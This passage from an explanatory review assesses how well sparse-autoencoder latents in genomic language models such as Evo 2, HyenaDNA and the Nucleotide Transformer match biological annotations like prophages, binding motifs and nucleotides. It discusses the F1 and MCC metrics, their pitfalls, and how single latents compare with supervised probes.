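The latent can't be recognising viral DNA in the scrambled spacers, since they contain none. The pattern depends on the repeats. When every repeat is the same artificial sequence, the latent becomes active again from the third spacer, perhaps because the model has processed enough copies to detect the new sequence as a repeat.

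Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses instead of having memorised viral sequences. The experiment is stronger evidence against memorisation than for an association with viruses, because the latent may represent something broader that prophages and spacers share, such as DNA that differs from its surroundings. The experiment also covers only one array, and the latent may behave differently in other bacteria.

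### The visualizer and the published version

Two public descriptions of this work mention more scoring than the preprint reports. Goodfire describes a large-scale comparison of latents and concepts using Simon and Zou's domain-adjusted F1, but gives no numbers. Arc Institute, the non-profit that co-developed Evo 2, has an online tool called the *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* that displays latents on 100 bacterial genomes. The tool's description states that the latents are ordered by classification accuracy and that many have very high F1 scores, but it doesn't give figures either.

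According to the preprint, its viewer contains 104 genomes and shows the 50 largest activations at each base, without applying the BatchTopK rule used in training. A latent can therefore be active at a base in the viewer but inactive there under BatchTopK, or the reverse, so F1 computed from one set of activations would not apply exactly to the other.

*Nature* published the study in March 2026 as *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), with slightly more cautious claims about the latents than in the preprint. The preprint's abstract states that Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features", while the published abstract refers to "representations associated with biological features". The preprint's main figure caption presents the exon and intron latents as usable for annotating the mammoth genome. In the *Nature* caption, reproduced in Cowing's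 *With Evo 2, AI Can Model And Design The Genetic Code* (2026), they "generalize to a segment of" that genome. The *Nature* wording fits the evidence much better, since the evidence comes from a single gene.

Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post that accompanied publication, lists updates that mostly concern laboratory tests of DNA designed with the model. The list mentions no new matching of latents to annotations.

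### What a search for one concept can show

Starting from a concept biologists care about is an efficient way to find out whether a dictionary has a latent for it. If f/1050 reliably marks the starts of exons in new genes, that result does not depend on the other 32,767 latents.

The search would return a top latent even for intervals placed at random on the chromosome, because some latent always has the largest difference. A useful control would be to shift all the intervals along the chromosome by the same distance, which preserves their lengths and spacing, and repeat the search. The top latent for the real annotation should have a much larger difference than the top latents for many shifted copies.

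A failed search is also hard to interpret, because Evo 2 may not represent the concept, or the dictionary may have divided it among several latents that each score poorly. And the method can't find concepts that nobody thought to look for.

The preprint doesn't report what share of the latents match any annotation. Its text identifies seven matched latents by number, or 0.02% of the main dictionary, but this reflects how many concepts the team chose to describe. The team measured all 32,768 latents only for how often and how strongly each is active on the *E. coli* genome and on an equally long stretch of human chromosome 17. These measurements separate latents that are more active on bacterial DNA from those more active on human DNA, but don't link them to annotations. The dictionary's weights are public, as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, so other researchers can score all of its latents against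 a wider set of concepts.

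## Tests of genomic latents across more genomes, concepts and models

The Evo 2 latent tested most thoroughly on new genomes is f/19746, the prophage latent. Brixi and colleagues found it by contrastive search but did not measure its precision or recall. Other groups have trained dictionaries on smaller DNA models and compared the latents with annotations of the human genome.

### The prophage latent on 80 genomes

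Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, ran f/19746 on 80 complete bacterial genomes from 47 species. Experts have annotated 386 prophages in these genomes. The original search used regions that the program geNomad had marked as viral, so a latent could score well by repeating geNomad's mistakes. Expert annotations largely remove that problem.

In some genomes, the latent was active in the prophages and almost nowhere else. In others, it had noisy background activity along the chromosome, or a few scattered activations unrelated to prophages.

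To turn these activations into predicted prophages, Lindsey and colleagues used an algorithm they had built for the language models in their benchmark:

1. Subtract the genome's average score from each segment's score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives a z-score.
2. Smooth the z-scores along the chromosome in both directions.
3. Apply a threshold, so that each segment counts as viral or bacterial.
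4. Merge viral segments that lie close together and discard regions that are too short.

After this processing, f/19746 had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636. Lindsey and colleagues trained a small neural network on Evo 2's activations, using labelled fragments of viral and bacterial DNA, and it reached 0.680.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the prediction and the label. With TP and FP for true and false positives, and TN and FN for true and false negatives,

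MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, random activity scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1. Suppose a genome has 1,000 segments, 50 of them in prophages, and a latent is active on 40 of those 50 and on 10 others. Its F1 is 0.80 and its MCC is 0.79. The two measures are usually close for rare concepts but differ for common ones. The F1 of an always-active latent rises as the concept becomes more common, while its MCC is 0 by convention.

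The score of 0.636 depends on the processing as well as the latent. For the neural network, the same steps raised the MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. They cut the false positive rate from 12.5% to 1.2% and lowered recall only from 76% to 74%. Lindsey and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each model and do not mention using separate genomes to do so, so both final scores may be somewhat too high.

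### Exact in one genome and wrong in another

A fixed activation threshold can fail in one of two genomes even when a latent responds to prophages equally well in both. Suppose the latent's activation is 2 units higher in prophages than elsewhere, but the background is 0 in one genome and 1.5 in the other. A threshold of 1 marks exactly the prophages in the first genome and the whole chromosome in the second. Lindsey and colleagues use z-scores because they saw that the background level depends on the genome. This correction can't help where the latent is no more active in prophages than elsewhere. In a genome without prophages, it can create false peaks, because dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies weak noise.

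The scores also vary widely between genomes because the test genomes have few prophages, five each on average. In a genome with only one, the MCC is close to 1 if the latent finds it and close to 0 if it doesn't. The average over genomes doesn't show this variation. If half the genomes scored 0.95 and half scored 0.32, the average would be almost the same as if every genome scored 0.636.

Another possible reason is that the latent responds to something broader than prophages. The CRISPR experiment by Brixi and colleagues did not rule out that f/19746 represents DNA that differs from its surroundings. Such a latent would appear to detect only prophages in a genome where they are the only foreign DNA, but would have low precision in a genome with many genomic islands, which are other blocks of genes acquired from outside.

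Lindsey and colleagues examined this kind of error by hand, reviewing 305 regions outside the annotated prophages that at least two of their language models had flagged. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. Another 113 had only a weak viral signal, 47 were genomic islands or similar mobile DNA, and 31 were unlikely to be viral. The annotations are therefore incomplete, and the published scores are a little too low, but missing labels explain only a minority of the apparent errors. The regions came from the language models' pooled predictions, so the proportions for f/19746 alone may differ.

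Lindsey and colleagues suggest two explanations for the uneven results: Evo 2 may have had too little training data from some groups of bacteria, or it may spread the prophage signal over several latents. A classifier that uses the whole activation vector can combine a spread-out signal, so its score gives some idea of how much the second explanation could account for. It scores only 0.044 higher than the single latent and 0.114 lower than geNomad, which compares sequences with known viral genes and scores 0.794. Most of the gap between the latent and geNomad is therefore not specific to the latent. It could still come from the classifier's training, which used isolated fragments rather than whole chromosomes.

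geNomad is still the better choice for finding prophages. ProkBERT-mini, a model with 110 million parameters trained on bacterial and viral DNA, also scored slightly higher than f/19746, at 0.658, after Lindsey and colleagues trained it for the task. The latent's score is still impressive for a single unit from a dictionary trained without labels.

### A benchmark of human annotations

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, an ICML 2026 paper, introduces a benchmark of human genome annotations and interpretability measures designed for genomes, using Evo 2 as the main case. Latents did better than raw embeddings, the model's own activation vectors, in 42 of 55 concept evaluations. But latents can beat raw embeddings without matching the concept well. Only 26 evaluations had an F1 above 0.7, so at least 16 of the 42 wins had an F1 of 0.7 or less.

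If each comparison were a coin flip, the probability of 42 or more wins out of 55 would be less than 1 in 10,000. The true probability is higher because genomic concepts overlap and their evaluations are unlikely to be independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation for the advantage.

The encoder computes each latent from the raw vector, so a latent can't contain information that the vector lacks. Its advantage is that it can collect a concept in one unit. In the 13 evaluations without a win, the dictionary may have split the concept among several latents, in which case combining them would help. Or one neuron in the raw vector may already have tracked the concept well, so the concept would need no dictionary.

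The latents' advantage was clearest in the intermediate layers. Goodfire and the Evo 2 team chose layer 26 of 32 based on an initial inspection, so the public dictionary may not come from the best layer for human annotations. A weak match between one of its latents and an annotation is therefore poor evidence about Evo 2 as a whole.

Dictionaries trained on a mixture of species recovered human annotations better, plausibly because much of what distinguishes a human coding sequence, such as its repeating three-base pattern, also occurs in other species. This supports the Evo 2 team's decision to train their main dictionary on bacteria and eukaryotes together. Dictionaries trained on longer stretches of DNA also recovered human annotations better.

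### Nucleotides and binding sites in a small model

The HyenaDNA study uses simpler labels, which makes its errors easier to trace. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained a dictionary of 8,192 latents on the third layer of HyenaDNA, a small model of the human genome. They labelled every base of human chromosome 14 with its nucleotide and with binding sites from JASPAR, a database of the DNA patterns that transcription factors recognise. They treated a latent as active above a fixed threshold of 0.15 and computed precision, recall and F1 as Simon and Zou had done for proteins, except that they counted recall by base.

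| Label | Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide A | f/7597 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Nucleotide T | f/2741 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Nucleotide C | f/357 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Nucleotide G | f/1518 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Binding motif MA1596.1 | f/3165 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Binding motif MA2121.1 | f/5912 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Binding motif MA0829.3 | f/5638 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
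| Binding motif MA0052.5 | f/1764 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The nucleotide scores are surprisingly low, given that the labels are complete and HyenaDNA receives each base as input. Either several latents represent the same nucleotide, each active next to different bases, or many activations fall below the 0.15 threshold. In both cases, the low scores result from the dictionary or the threshold, not from HyenaDNA or the labels.

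F1 also understates how well f/7597, the latent for A, matches that base. About 30% of human bases are A, so a latent active everywhere would have an F1 of 0.46, only slightly below the measured 0.52. The same always-active latent would have an MCC of 0, while the precision and recall of f/7597 imply an MCC of about 0.46. The latent clearly responds to A, though it misses most of them. However, matching a nucleotide is weak evidence that a model has learned any biology, because Simon and Zou found hundreds of latents for single amino acids even in a protein model with shuffled weights.

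The results for binding motifs are more impressive because motifs are much rarer than nucleotides, so a precision of 0.70 or more can't come from chance activity. Their low recall could be due to HyenaDNA processing DNA from left to right, as Evo 2 does. Its activations at the first base of a motif can't depend on the bases that follow. Suppose a motif is 12 bases long and becomes recognisable at the seventh. A latent that detects every copy can then be active only on the last six bases, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. A latent that covers half of the copies completely would have the same scores. Counting recall by site would distinguish them, giving the first latent a recall of 1 and the second 0.5.

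A match to a JASPAR motif also doesn't show that a latent detects protein binding, because many copies of a motif never bind a protein. These scores measure only whether the latent responds to sequences similar to those in the database. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* trains dictionaries on Borzoi, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA. It compares the latents' sequence patterns directly with known motifs and finds hundreds of significant matches. This method doesn't penalise a latent for covering only part of a site but, as with Evo 2's binding motifs, it doesn't measure recall.

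Guan and colleagues give scores for four of the hundreds of motifs in JASPAR, and do not describe testing the chosen latents on a separate chromosome. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, criticise this kind of reporting. They used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on interpreting machine learning in genomics and found that most reported only one to three successes and typically did not mention failures.

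Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the choice of motif can matter. They tested five methods that score each base by its importance to a model's prediction, on models trained to predict where transcription factors bind. For each sequence, they took the stretch with the highest total importance and measured its overlap with the experimentally supported site. In Nucleotide Transformer v3, one of the three models, the results depended strongly on the factor:

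| Transcription factor | Binding motif | Typical overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | long and distinctive | median above 0.5 |
| MAX | chosen as an easy case | median 0.2–0.4 |
| GATA1 | about six bases, often inexact | median 0.2–0.4 for most methods |
| SP1 | in DNA rich in G and C | close to 0 |
| TBP | in DNA rich in A and T | close to 0 |

These methods don't use latents, so the overlaps aren't direct evidence about any dictionary, but latents probably have the same problem. A latent for DNA rich in G and C would be active at many SP1 sites and across much other DNA, so one or two good examples could make it look like an SP1 detector.

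### Regulatory labels in the Nucleotide Transformer

*Hidden State Genomics* (2026) describes a wider search in Nucleotide Transformer v2, a model with 500 million parameters. The project trained dictionaries on all 24 layers and labelled latents by correlating their activations with regulatory tracks, which record signals such as protein binding or gene activity along the genome. The labels were inconsistent from layer to layer and, according to the paper, insufficient for causal interpretation.

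Some of this inconsistency probably comes from the labels. Many regulatory signals differ between cell types, but the DNA is essentially the same in all of them. A model that receives only DNA has no information about cell type, so its latents can't match a signal that is present in a liver cell and absent in a neuron. Copies of a motif that lack the signal in a given cell type lower a latent's precision, just as missing labels do.

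The model's input format also makes single-base labels harder to match. The Nucleotide Transformer reads DNA in chunks of six bases, and each latent has one activation per chunk. If researchers score base by base, a latent active on exactly the chunks that contain the last base of an exon has a precision of 1/6 and an F1 of 0.29. For a 10-base motif that can start anywhere in a chunk, the highest precision with full recall is 0.67 on average. Labelling whole chunks would remove this penalty but make the positions less exact.

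Because correlation was not enough, *Hidden State Genomics* turns to the narrower question of which latents distinguish DNA that binds cisplatin, a cancer drug, from DNA that doesn't. It changes the activations of candidate latents and measures the effect on a separate classifier of cisplatin binding. Changing some latents could make the predictive signal collapse, while changing others shifted the prediction gradually and in combination. The paper concludes that the model represents local sequence patterns better than regulation that depends on many distant elements. This conclusion is reasonable for cisplatin, but the tests cover only one kind of binding.

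*Decode-gLM* (2025) reports more favourable results for the same family of models. Its dictionaries covered more than 100 kinds of annotation across several layers and model sizes, and the researchers used a model with random weights as a control. One latent matched an enhancer, a DNA element that boosts gene activity, from cytomegalovirus, although the training data was supposed to exclude viruses. The researchers traced this to contamination in the reference databases. The apparent false match was therefore due to an error in the data, much like the missing Nudix box in Swiss-Prot.

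The two results are compatible. A viral enhancer has a distinctive sequence that is nearly the same wherever it occurs, while a regulatory track can mark very different sequences. It is also easier to cover 100 annotations somewhere across many layers than to get consistent labels in every layer.

### Latents and supervised probes

When no latent matches a concept, a supervised probe trained on the same activations can help explain why. If the probe succeeds, the model has the information, but the dictionary has failed to isolate it in one latent. If the probe fails too, the model may lack the information or the labels may be wrong.

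Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026), in *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, found latents associated with antibiotic resistance in the public Evo 2 dictionary, but these were less consistent than probes. A linear probe separated resistance genes from other genes with an AUROC of 0.888, and a probe that learned which bases to weight most reached 0.977. They compared the latents' average activations but did not test the chosen latents on new data. They acknowledge that the comparison between probes and latents was unequal, because they trained the probes on the target data and used the dictionary without further training.

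Their averaging may have further disadvantaged the latents. A typical gene in the data has about 1,000 bases, and most regions included up to 2,000 bases on each side. A latent active only inside the gene could therefore lose four fifths of its average activation. The dictionary also reconstructed Evo 2's vectors poorly on short reads of about 300 bases, where its error was about a quarter of the error from replacing the vectors with zeros.

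*Sparse Autoencoder Interpretability of the METAGENE-1 Genomic Foundation Model*, a student project by Jain, Jackson and colleagues, shows a similar gap between single latents and probes in a model trained on DNA and RNA from wastewater. They used 20,000 short viral sequences, half of them labelled as pathogens. At layer 8, 52 of 32,768 latents had an F1 above 0.7 for this label, and at layer 32 only four did. Because half of the sequences were positive, a latent active on every sequence would score 0.67. A probe on all the latents at layer 8 had an F1 of 0.96.

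Some of the latents were specific to one virus, such as human astrovirus, and were never active on the harmless sequences. Such a latent has perfect precision for the label "pathogen", but its F1 is low because it detects only one of the many viruses the label covers. The probe does better because it can add up many of these latents. Its score may be inflated, though, because a random split can put sequences from the same virus in both the training and test sets.

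### Length, rarity and the source of the errors

The studies use different models and measures, so their scores can't be ranked, but the likely causes of error differ by type of concept.

| Concept | Typical length | Result for single latents | Likeliest causes of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide, in Guan and colleagues | 1 base | F1 of 0.48–0.69 | dictionary or threshold |
| Binding motif, in Guan and colleagues | roughly 10 bases | F1 of 0.46–0.58 for four chosen motifs | left-to-right processing, or missed sites |
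| Regulatory signal, in *Hidden State Genomics* | often hundreds of bases | inconsistent across layers | labels that depend on cell type |
| Resistance gene, in Guntoro and colleagues | about 1,000 bases | higher average activation, no tested score | dictionary and averaging |
| Prophage, in Lindsey and colleagues | tens of thousands of bases | MCC of 0.636 | similar mobile DNA, uneven training data |

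Long regions are easier to detect mainly because errors in a latent's activations can be corrected afterwards. A prophage of 40,000 bases contains 20 stretches of 2,000 bases, so if a latent is active in 15 of them, smoothing and merging can recover the whole region. The same steps would remove a single stray activation. Such correction doesn't work for a 10-base motif, because smoothing over thousands of bases would erase it along with the noise.

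However, length doesn't guarantee a good match. Regulatory signals are longer than binding motifs but gave less consistent results, because their labels depend on more than the sequence. Rarity doesn't rule out a good match either, since the latents for rare binding motifs had about the same precision as those for single nucleotides, which are among the most common labels. But stray activations lower precision more when a label is rare, and a test on a few selected regions could easily miss them, while a scan of whole genomes would not.
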